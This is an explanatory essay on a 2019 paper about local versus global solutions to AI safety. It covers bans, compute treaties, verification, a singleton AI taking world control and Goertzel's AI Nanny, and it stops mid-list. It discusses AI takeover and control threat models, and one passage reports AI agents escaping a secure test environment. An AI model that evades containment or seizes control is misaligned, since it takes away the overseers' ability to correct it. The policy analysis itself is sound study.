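# Global and local solutions to the AI safety problem: the argument of Turchin, Denkenberger and Green

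## The distinction between local and global solutions

Researchers on extreme risks use "AI safety" to mean the problem of preventing a global catastrophe from AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Most work on it concerns the design of a single system. Alignment research tries to make an AI's goals and behaviour match what its designers, or humanity at large, intend. "Boxing" confines an AI so that it has little contact with the outside world. Neither protects against an AI that somebody else builds without such precautions.

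*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) examines that gap. At the time, Alexey Turchin worked at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, David Denkenberger at the University of Alaska Fairbanks and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and Brian Patrick Green at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics.

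Turchin, Denkenberger and Green call a safety measure local if it affects only one AI, as alignment and boxing do. A global solution covers every potential AI in the world, whoever builds it. One example is a worldwide renunciation of the technology. Another is to use the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, to keep others from arising. The distinction depends on how far a measure's effects reach and is not simply one between engineering and politics, since a single laboratory could carry out the second example.

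The central claim, which follows from the definitions, is that a local solution that nobody can apply globally "cannot in itself determine the course of human history", because many other AIs may appear with different properties. To settle the outcome, a local solution needs what the authors call an external transfer mechanism, and they name two in the introduction. An international agreement could get every developer to use the method, or the first AI built with it could become a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

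An agreement needs the consent of rivals, including those who expect to gain by cheating, whereas a singleton needs only one developer with a lead large enough to dominate the world. But a mistake in the design of that one AI would affect everyone. The pairing predates 2019. In June 2015, Nate Soares, who had just become head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, told an online forum that he could see only two paths to a good outcome. One was an aligned AI powerful enough to stop badly aligned systems from improving themselves explosively, and the other was a very large amount of global coordination. Soares thought both were hard but found the aligned AI slightly more promising.

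The speed of takeoff, the rise of AI from about human level to far above it, partly determines which mechanism is realistic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, describes a slow takeoff as one that lasts years and a fast one as a jump within months or even minutes. A fast takeoff favours a singleton because the leader may be out of reach before anyone can respond. It also leaves anyone who has not already solved the control problem very little time to do so. Turchin and colleagues point out that more AIs will exist side by side in a slow takeoff.

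### Why other projects matter

The reasoning becomes clearer with an earlier argument by Daniel Dewey. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, supposes that each AI project carries some existential risk, roughly a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. The chance of survival then decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. Each new project multiplies humanity's chances by a number below one. If project *i* causes a catastrophe with probability *pᵢ*, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* projects is

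(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*).

Suppose there are 20 projects, each carrying a 10% risk, and a new safety method cuts the risk to 1% for any project that adopts it. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Dewey or from Turchin and colleagues.

| Who adopts the method | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 12% |
| One project, which becomes perfectly safe | 14% |
| Ten projects, at 1% risk each | 32% |
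| Ten projects, which become perfectly safe | 35% |
| Nineteen projects, at 1% risk each | 74% |
| All 20 projects, at 1% risk each | 82% |

In this example, spreading a method to more projects matters much more than perfecting it. Perfecting it for the ten projects that already use it adds three percentage points to the chance of survival, while persuading the other ten to adopt the imperfect version adds fifty. A single holdout lowers the chance by eight points. Even with universal adoption, the chance of survival keeps falling as projects accumulate, and after 100 projects at 1% risk each it is down to 37%. Dewey therefore looks for ways to end the risk period as well as ways to make it safer.

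Dewey finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the existential risk from a fast AI takeoff: international coordination, a sovereign AI that acts on its own authority, a human project that AI has made powerful enough, and some other decisive technological advantage. Any of them has to deal with the projects that a purely local solution misses, those unable or unwilling to invest in robust control.

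The arithmetic rests on two disputable assumptions, the first of which is that the projects' outcomes are independent. If one unknown fact about machine intelligence determined whether all the projects succeeded or failed together, the chance of survival at 10% risk would be 90%, however many projects there were. Real projects share techniques, staff and published research, so the true chance probably lies between 12% and 90%.

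Dewey's calculation also assumes that safe AIs do nothing to stop unsafe ones. If the first AI turned out safe and could block every dangerous successor, only the first project's 10% risk would count. If each safe AI instead halved the risk from the next project, the probability of survival would level off at about 81%, however many projects followed. Much of the disagreement over global solutions concerns whether safe AIs could provide such protection, and what the drawbacks would be.

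### Levels of safety and kinds of global solution

"Safe" can mean anything from bare survival to a flourishing civilisation. Turchin and colleagues therefore rank outcomes by human well-being, on the model of an earlier scale by Brian Tomasik that centred on suffering. Their five levels are:

1. **"Last man".** At least one human being survives the creation of strong AI, perhaps in a "zoo" or as an upload, a working copy of a human mind running on a computer.
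2. **"AI survivors".** A group of people lives on and may rebuild civilisation to some extent, for example because the AI halts or leaves Earth.
3. **"No AI".** No AI catastrophe occurs because there is no advanced AI to cause one. Either a ban holds or the technology never gets that far.
4. **"Better now".** Civilisation continues in almost its present form, and AI cures diseases, slows ageing and prevents crime. The authors think this outcome would probably involve an AI Nanny, a system of limited intelligence that keeps dangerous technology in check.
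5. **"Infinite good".** A benevolent superintelligence achieves the greatest possible value for humans, in forms that people today cannot imagine.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green accept levels three to five and reject the two lowest, which in their view involve unimaginable suffering and a risk of extinction. This standard is more forgiving than Bostrom's, which, as they report it, counts anything short of the full realisation of human potential as an existential risk. They accept "No AI" as an outcome, although a permanent world without advanced AI might well fail Bostrom's test. However, they reject a ban as a way of achieving it.

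Turchin, Denkenberger and Green argue that global solutions are easier to classify than local ones because all global solutions depend on one main variable, the number of AI systems that will eventually exist. They use this variable to divide global solutions into four groups.

- With **no AI**, a ban or some other obstacle prevents anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks.
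- With **one AI**, the first superintelligent system prevents the creation of others or limits the harm they can do.
- With **many AIs**, a network of systems balances its members against one another and acts together against any rogue.
- With **humans inside AI**, people become part of the system through augmentation, uploading or close teamwork with machines.

The number of AIs does not fully separate the groups. The fourth group concerns what an AI consists of. A global surveillance system of "AI police" appears in the paper's list of one-AI solutions, but the abstract uses the same name for the many-AI group. The count is still useful because it shows what each proposal must achieve: keep the number of AIs at zero, keep it at one, or make a larger number stable.

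The whole survey assumes that AI above the human level is possible in the relatively near future, meaning the 21st century, and that the world's social and political structure will be roughly the same as now when such AI arrives. The second assumption is more fragile, at least if takeoff is slow, because AI that takes years to pass from human level to superintelligence could change economies, armies and governments along the way.

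### How the paper came about

The work began in 2015, when Turchin set out to map Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of proposed responses to catastrophic AI risk. The survey had sorted the responses into social measures, external constraints on an AI and internal constraints built into it. Turchin added three categories: the use of AI to create safe AI, solutions on several levels at once, and general requirements for any theory of AI safety. By the standard Turchin and colleagues later adopted, most of the proposals in the survey were local.

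*Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, a draft by Turchin and Denkenberger, introduced the local–global distinction and the four groups. The two submitted an entry with the same title to a 2018 contest on the dangers of an AI race, organised by the AI company GoodAI. Six of the 59 entries won money, according to Marek Rosa's *Solving the AI Race finalists* (2018), and GoodAI's *Round results* lists theirs among the top solutions, which won $3,000 each. Yampolskiy, whose survey had started the project, was one of the five judges, but GoodAI removed the names from entries before the judges saw them.

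The draft put the central claim more strongly. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that a local solution which cannot be applied globally "will not affect course of human history", since many other AIs *will* appear. In the published version, such a solution cannot *determine* that course by itself, since other AIs *may* appear. The later wording is easier to defend because, in the worked example, one perfectly safe project does change the odds, from 12% to 14%, though this is far too little to settle the outcome.

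The journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* received Turchin and colleagues' manuscript in December 2018 and published it two months later, with the reports of three anonymous reviewers. One reviewer called the text "somewhat chaotic and messy" and found that it mainly surveyed other people's work, without a strong new component. Another thought that the four-way division "doesn't take much thinking about" and asked which forces would decide between the outcomes. This reviewer also objected to the unstated premise that geopolitics and capitalism would continue much as before, but recommended publication. The third wanted the thesis and assumptions spelled out, and asked how the paper related to big data.

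In response, the authors stated their assumptions, added a closing section and changed the focus from classification to the best relation between local and global solutions. This improved the paper. A list of global solutions is mostly a catalogue, but asking which local methods could spread safely gives a safety researcher a reason to prefer one design to another before either exists. The authors answered the reviewer's question about driving forces less fully. According to the published abstract, the final choice depends on unknown variables such as the speed of AI progress.

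### If safe AI is also the best AI

An argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenges the central claim. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, he argues that AI which is both efficient and safe would address the most serious concerns "regardless of how well or poorly society coordinates". An efficient system does its tasks as cheaply and effectively as anything else that available technology allows. A safe system applies its efforts as its users would want and leaves them in effective control of most of the resources it gains.

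If both conditions hold, a developer gives up nothing by choosing the safe design and loses control by choosing an unsafe one. Self-interest then leads developers to choose safe designs without a treaty or a singleton to compel them. Turchin and colleagues come close to this idea when they suggest selling safety tools, reasoning that any reasonable AI creator would want a proven way to place goals in an AI. On this reading, alignment is still a local solution, but self-interest transfers it to other developers.

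How much coordination remains necessary depends on the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems. When unsafe systems are more productive, resources invested in them compound faster, and people who insist on safety gradually lose influence. Christiano's Arbital essay estimates that in today's economy, a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the proportional influence of unsafe investments by 30 to 1,000 every decade, so even a tiny unsafe sector would soon matter to everyone. Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. Raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of the best available efficiency is therefore worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%.

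Coordination is still useful, and Christiano does not claim otherwise. His essay calls for both technical and social progress, since strength in one can compensate for weakness in the other. Even if a safe system were perfectly efficient, some people might prefer an unsafe AI because they share its values or because they value the spread of intelligence for its own sake.

Turchin and colleagues partly answer this objection, although they do not present their point as a reply to Christiano. In their discussion of safety tools for sale, they note that an owner could still align an AI with a "dangerous, egoistic goal". The objection uses "safe" to mean safe for the user, but an AI that does exactly what its owner asks can still endanger everyone else. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom*, similarly separate direct from social goals for AI systems.

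However, "dangerous" and "egoistic" should be considered separately. Selfish owners are common, and a world of obedient AIs working for them could be unjust or violent, but most of them want to go on living in it, and few people want to destroy it. The reply therefore does not show that ordinary selfishness is likely to cause a global catastrophe, though it does show that universal alignment would fall short of the paper's definition of a global solution, under which no AI on Earth is dangerous.

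The reply is stronger when it concerns destructive owners, where the outcome depends on how much harm a small actor can do. If power stays roughly proportional to resources, everyone else's aligned AIs should be able to contain a malicious few, and Christiano's conclusion largely holds. Turchin and colleagues worry that it may not, because a single AI might build a very large cobalt bomb or a lethal virus before others could react. Humanity's chance of survival would then decay as Dewey described, with malicious owners in place of careless projects. Cheap and efficient AI would make this worse in one respect, since it would have many more owners than there are laboratories. If each of 1,000 owners independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival would again be about 37%, even if every AI were perfectly aligned.

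## Bans, restrictions and international control

If nobody built advanced AI, there would be no careless projects and no malicious owners of powerful systems. Turchin and colleagues group the ways of preventing advanced AI under "no AI" and recommend none of them. Since 2019, other researchers have made a much fuller case for stopping AI development.

### The case for a halt

In 2015, Soares thought that building an aligned AI was a slightly more promising way to stop dangerous systems than worldwide coordination. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since shifted its focus from alignment research to policy, and its governance team now prefers coordination. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) start from the fact that AI companies are openly trying to build systems that outperform human experts at nearly everything. Nobody knows how to inspect or choose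 the goals that such systems acquire in training. Learning how may take decades, but the systems may arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Barnett and Scher conclude that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction, and that governments should stop frontier development worldwide until they have good reason to think it can resume safely.

They call this a Halt, but they mainly ask for an "Off Switch" because governments do not currently want a Halt. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI everywhere if governments decide to. Someone can support an Off Switch without expecting to use it, and it would also help against terrorists or an AI that had escaped from its developer.

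Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other futures. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control development elsewhere. A light-touch world resembles the present one, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. In the third, great powers hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows.

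| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. They rate a halt as having a low risk of war because their scenario assumes that the great powers have agreed to it. The rating does not cover whether the powers would agree, but Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among a halt's drawbacks.

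Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the text of an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against far less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that under the precautionary principle and the right to life, scientific uncertainty does not excuse states from acting against a threat that may be irreversible. States would therefore be legally obliged to regulate AI, though not necessarily to ban it.

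A large danger does not by itself make a treaty the right remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this point about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The decision to stop also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now, and the book argues far less fully for these than for the danger.

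Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A national halt is therefore a local measure and, like others, leaves other projects running. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to police how AI is run as well as how it is trained, which is more intrusive. This is a good argument against waiting for proof of danger, but it would have applied just as well in 2015, so governments cannot use it to decide which year to stop.

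### The options considered in 2019

Turchin and colleagues thought a global ban was unfeasible under the conditions at the time and likely to help only bad actors. They suggested that developed countries could outlaw self-improving AI, which redesigns itself to become more capable, and that this might serve as a proxy for a global ban. Military coalitions could then impose the ban on smaller, rogue states, as in Iraq in 2003. But Iraq also shows that enforcement can go badly wrong without reliable verification, because the coalition found no stockpiles of the weapons it had gone to war over.

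A United Nations agency might be a less drastic option. It could set safety protocols for AI and inspect facilities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. When the IAEA fails, states resort to sanctions or military force. Turchin and colleagues think AI would require much tighter and swifter control, so the agency would itself need the power to use force, including cyberweapons and possibly nuclear weapons. That would make it "functionally equivalent to a world government" whose sole purpose was to contain AI. They expect little or no support for giving anyone the power to destroy laboratories on the basis of a theory.

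How far an international agency would need its own power to use force depends on the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build dangerous AI after deciding to cheat. The agency would have to strike almost at once if the country needed only weeks, but if it needed years, diplomacy and sanctions would have time to work and states could keep control over the use of force.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an executive council, initially the United States and China, would make decisions, and member states would enforce the agreement themselves, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a project. Two governments policing each other and everyone else would not be a world government, though smaller countries might see little difference. The draft also allows existing AI chips to remain in use under supervision, which Scher and colleagues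 concede could make the breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, breakout might take a violator a decade or more.

Governments could also restrict a scarce input instead of outlawing AI itself. Turchin and colleagues list supercomputers, programmers, knowledge, chip factories, internet access and electricity, and judge chip factories the scarcest. They counted around 200 in the world, each costing billions of dollars. Closing them would end the supply of new computers, but it would also do serious economic damage, and existing computers, including many graphics cards, might already be enough to create AI. Recent proposals target specialised AI chips, so they would spare most other electronics.

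Turchin and colleagues consider delaying AI no more promising. The recession of 2008 had no measurable effect on the speed of AI development, so they think only an economic collapse large enough to disrupt world trade would slow it much. They mention public fear, heavy regulation, ridicule and disinformation as other ways to slow it, but think it is too late to marginalise the field. They reject destroying the world's AI laboratories or electronics, for instance by nuclear attack, as impractical and morally unacceptable, because it could cause mass starvation or even extinction, and any survivors who rebuilt civilisation could build AI again.

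Turchin, Denkenberger and Green conclude that all of these measures would be unethical, because of the benefits lost, and ineffective, because of the intense pressure to build AI. The ethical objection is strongest against a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would end, though possibly after decades, and that would leave today's AI in use and allow new narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The harm would then come mostly from delay, which is still serious because people would die in the meantime of diseases that better AI would have cured. The strength of the ethical objection depends heavily on whether a halt would work. If the risk of extinction is anywhere near 10% and a halt would remove most of it, the delay seems justified. If a halt would not work, people would suffer the same harm for little or no protection.

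### Verifying a limit

Most treaty proposals limit the computation that developers may use to train a model, because capability tends to rise with computation and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model. The proposal would also require anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

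At half their peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cheat with one small, unmonitored cluster could not quickly train a model that needs that much computation. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the same 16 chips could do it in about a week.

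For this reason, the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think governments could verify compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But checking what so many people are working on is much harder than counting chips, and this is probably the weakest part of the plan. It would become even weaker once AI systems could do the research themselves.

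Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023. They found broad support for computing thresholds, but the proposed levels at which regulation would begin ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

Their own proposal is a conditional treaty, under which crossing the threshold would trigger scrutiny instead of a ban. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up as public bodies to test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors could check developers' security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used.

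A conditional treaty would sacrifice fewer benefits than a halt if AI turned out to be manageable, since work could continue until an institute objected. However, inspectors would have a harder job than under a halt, because they would have to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests for this. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

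Trust is also a problem, because an institute may get full access only to models from its own country, and the Americans and the Chinese might each have to take the other's word about the rest. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese bodies together performed similar functions.

Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method for checking on other countries, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, devices built into the chips. This order is discouraging because customs records can help establish where chips have gone, but inspectors would need the harder methods to find out what the chips are doing.

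### Enforcing it on the unwilling

Verification can expose a violation but cannot stop it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which signed but later withdrew. This is a respectable record for arms control, but it would not be good enough for Scher and colleagues, who hold that a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

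The United States already restricts access to AI chips without the consent of those it targets. Under its earlier restrictions, Chinese companies could use American chips remotely in other countries' data centres. A rule addressing this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Citing the risk of diversion, the government also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)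 that its aim was to prevent circumvention through third countries.

The rule is evidence that one government can impose limits far beyond its borders while it controls something that others need. It also shows that such limits can be evaded, since the government has had to extend them to rented data centres and five more countries. The rule has serious shortcomings as a model for a halt, because it sets no ceiling on what anyone may train, leaves American developers free to continue, and gives China another reason to make its own chips. Barnett and Scher warn that domestic chip production could eventually eliminate this means of control.

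Companies that want to slow down face a different obstacle, antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They allege an unlawful agreement among competitors that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no need to wait for one.

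A court may yet find that there was no agreement, or that it was lawful. Even so, the case points to a difficulty that Turchin and colleagues did not discuss. They worried about how to bind unwilling parties, but in the United States even willing competitors may need the government's permission to agree on restraints. Slowing down alone is legally safer but commercially hard. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" against doing so and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Both approaches therefore depend on governments, but according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation and attributed efforts to limit AI to a "conspiracy".

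### Support for a ban since 2019

Turchin and colleagues wrote that "not many" people argued for a global ban on AI. That is no longer true, at least for superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and of political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Greg Colbourn, commenting on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), quoted a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman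 AI until it is proven safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

However, signing a letter takes little effort. A letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, and no pause followed. The 2025 statement does not name an enforcer, and people who expect its two conditions to be met soon could sign it as readily as those who want a ban for decades. Turchin and colleagues dismissed a ban as unfeasible, and that reason has therefore held up better than their claim about its popularity. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, say that the political will for one does not yet exist.

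The 2019 paper also claimed that only a spectacular accident might persuade countries to create an agency with the power to destroy AI laboratories, and that such an accident could make a ban possible. Its example is a computer virus with machine-learning abilities that hacks hundreds of aircraft and crashes them into nuclear power plants. No such disaster has occurred and no global ban exists, so events have not refuted the claim. But the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite, is a precedent against it, because states prohibited a new kind of weapon in advance. The comparison is limited because that weapon had a single, narrow use. AI is likely to bring large economic and military gains well before the point at which development would have to stop, as Barnett and Scher acknowledge.

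Lesser warnings have at least prompted companies to act. Growing concern about AI evading human control led to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Later that month, according to Fortune, OpenAI said its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and it was pausing training for a second time. Governments may be slower to respond. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may react only to concrete harm. They want companies to report incidents so that smaller harms can build support for a treaty.

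Relying on an accident to change governments' minds is a gamble. It would have to be bad enough to persuade them but not so bad that nobody could act afterwards, and people might still disagree about what it meant. Barnett and Scher want the Off Switch in place beforehand for this reason. Even a government convinced by an accident would be in a poor position if it then had to spend months or years finding the chips.

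## One AI that prevents or polices the others

Besides a halt, which has to reach every dangerous project on Earth, Turchin and colleagues consider solutions in which one advanced AI stops the others. In the boldest version, a superintelligence gains world power by being the first. A more cautious proposal is the AI Nanny, which would give people time to decide what to do next and whose builders would keep it from improving itself much. Many countries could also build one AI together, in a project often compared to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. This idea concerns who builds the AI, so it can be combined with either of the others.

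### A first AI that takes control

If the first superintelligence can stop all others, making that one system safe makes the world safe. One competent team has to succeed once, and it does not need to persuade its rivals, inspect their data centres or even know how many rivals it has. Of the 20 risky projects in the earlier example, only the first to build a superintelligence would matter.

The first project might also be unusually careful. Turchin and colleagues compare it to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They argue that later nuclear programmes took less care. The Soviet Union, for example, exploded a bomb over its own troops. A team that was years ahead would have a "safety time gap" in which to work on safety before anyone caught up.

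The nuclear history only weakly supports this, because the United States also exposed its soldiers to nuclear tests, and two Los Alamos scientists died after criticality accidents in 1945 and 1946. A more serious problem is that a team that uses up its lead on safety work has no lead left for stopping its rivals.

Many supporters of this approach hoped for a benevolent superintelligence, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. In the 2000s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned to build the first one itself. Yudkowsky suggested basing its goals on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, reply that programming this would require many disputable judgements, and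 that people's extrapolated wishes might not agree. They also doubt that anyone can be very certain how a mind far more intelligent than ours will behave. This uncertainty matters more for an AI that controls the world than for one system among many, because nobody could correct its mistakes.

### Why the plan could start a war

Turchin and colleagues call this solution "intrinsically risky". To be the only one, an American AI must prevent a Chinese one from being created, which could be an act of war under international law. A state that announces such a plan, or fails to hide it, gives its rivals a reason to strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons. The authors cite the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who thought that building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack.

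The plan also encourages the development of military AI, since the first system would need the means to stop other AIs and to keep people from switching it off. Any rival AI in a late stage of development would resist, and humanity could perish or be held hostage in the resulting war. Safety research might suffer much earlier, because governments may treat an AI designed to take over the world as a cyberweapon and restrict publication of the safety theory it is based on.

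Interference does not always lead to war. The Stuxnet computer virus destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges without starting one, but it only delayed Iran's programme, whereas the first AI would have to stop its rivals permanently. The AI might also gain power peacefully, through commercial success or by becoming a negotiator whose services everyone wanted. Dewey distinguishes a proactive AI, which prevents others from arising, from a reactive one, which only limits their fast takeoffs or makes those takeoffs safe. A reactive AI would be less aggressive, but a rival government could not easily verify that a system capable of taking over would never do so, and might strike first out of fear even if the intentions behind the AI were good.

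Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they see the threat of attack as a possible source of stability. They argue that a state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Turchin and colleagues treat the threat as a reason not to attempt a takeover, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make it clear enough to deter one.

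The nuclear comparison is too favourable. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before a rival gained a decisive lead, based on an estimate of how close it was. Since AI progress is gradual and partly secret, a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and a fast takeoff might leave no time to decide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as "high", which therefore seems reasonable. Even successful deterrence would leave several projects running just below the level that provokes an attack.

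### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, looked for something easier to build than a Friendly AI. Goertzel's Nanny would be "somewhat above the human level", perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and automated buildings. Its architecture would contain explicit goals, and it would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. The built-in goals would include:

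- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
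- a mandate to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misinterpreting its goals.

Like a human nanny, the AI would stay only for a limited time, which Goertzel sets at 200 years but admits is arbitrary. People would use that time to work out how to bring about a good Singularity, the transformation that vastly superhuman AI might cause. They could launch the Nanny again if they needed longer, but if they solved the problem after 20 years, they would still have to wait for the 200 years to end.

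The case for building an AI Nanny has five premises. Halting technological progress is not feasible. Small groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Humans are becoming less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters. A Nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology that would probably lead to a good Singularity. The last premise, a value judgement, is that permanent or very long restrictions on new technology are undesirable.

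That value judgement fits poorly with a 200-year mandate, and *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever. The first premise is awkward too. Goertzel concedes that installing a Nanny would take either a unilateral seizure of power or much closer cooperation between the leading governments than exists today. Governments that could agree to give an AI control of the world could presumably agree to a halt. Goertzel's best answer is the third premise, that they could not enforce a halt without a Nanny to watch for violations.

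Asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after launch, when nobody could undo it, Goertzel answers "Oops." Goertzel also acknowledges that the builders might add a secret override that made the Nanny obey only them, but thinks an open, international and democratic project would reduce that risk. Goertzel still considers the Nanny better than the realistic alternatives.

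### Is a limited AI easier to make safe?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon criticised the Nanny in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), arguing that it may be as hard to build as a full Friendly AI. Turchin and colleagues state the objection more strongly, saying that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

Goertzel had already answered an unnamed critic's stronger version, that the Nanny would be the harder of the two. He found this "wholly implausible" because an AI that keeps redesigning itself must preserve its goals through every redesign, and its makers must predict something massively more intelligent than themselves. The Nanny's built-in limits would avoid both problems. Goertzel also thought an AI would have no reason to abandon its goals for selfish ones, since the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology.

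This reply is good but incomplete, because keeping goals stable is only part of alignment. The builders would still have to choose the right goals and get them into the machine. "Involuntary death" and "a strong majority" would need precise interpretations, and an AI in control of the world's robots could do immense harm if its interpretations were slightly wrong. Goertzel calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution" and relies on the Nanny's openness to correction, but the Nanny could also misinterpret the instruction to accept correction.

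Goertzel's optimism also depended on the AI having explicit goals that programmers could write down. Goertzel acknowledged that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if it closely copied the brain and its designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading systems do not copy the brain, but their developers understand them poorly and cannot simply write in their goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is therefore stronger against a Nanny built with current methods than against the kind Goertzel had in mind.

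Turchin and colleagues respond by considering weaker Nannies. They distinguish four levels:

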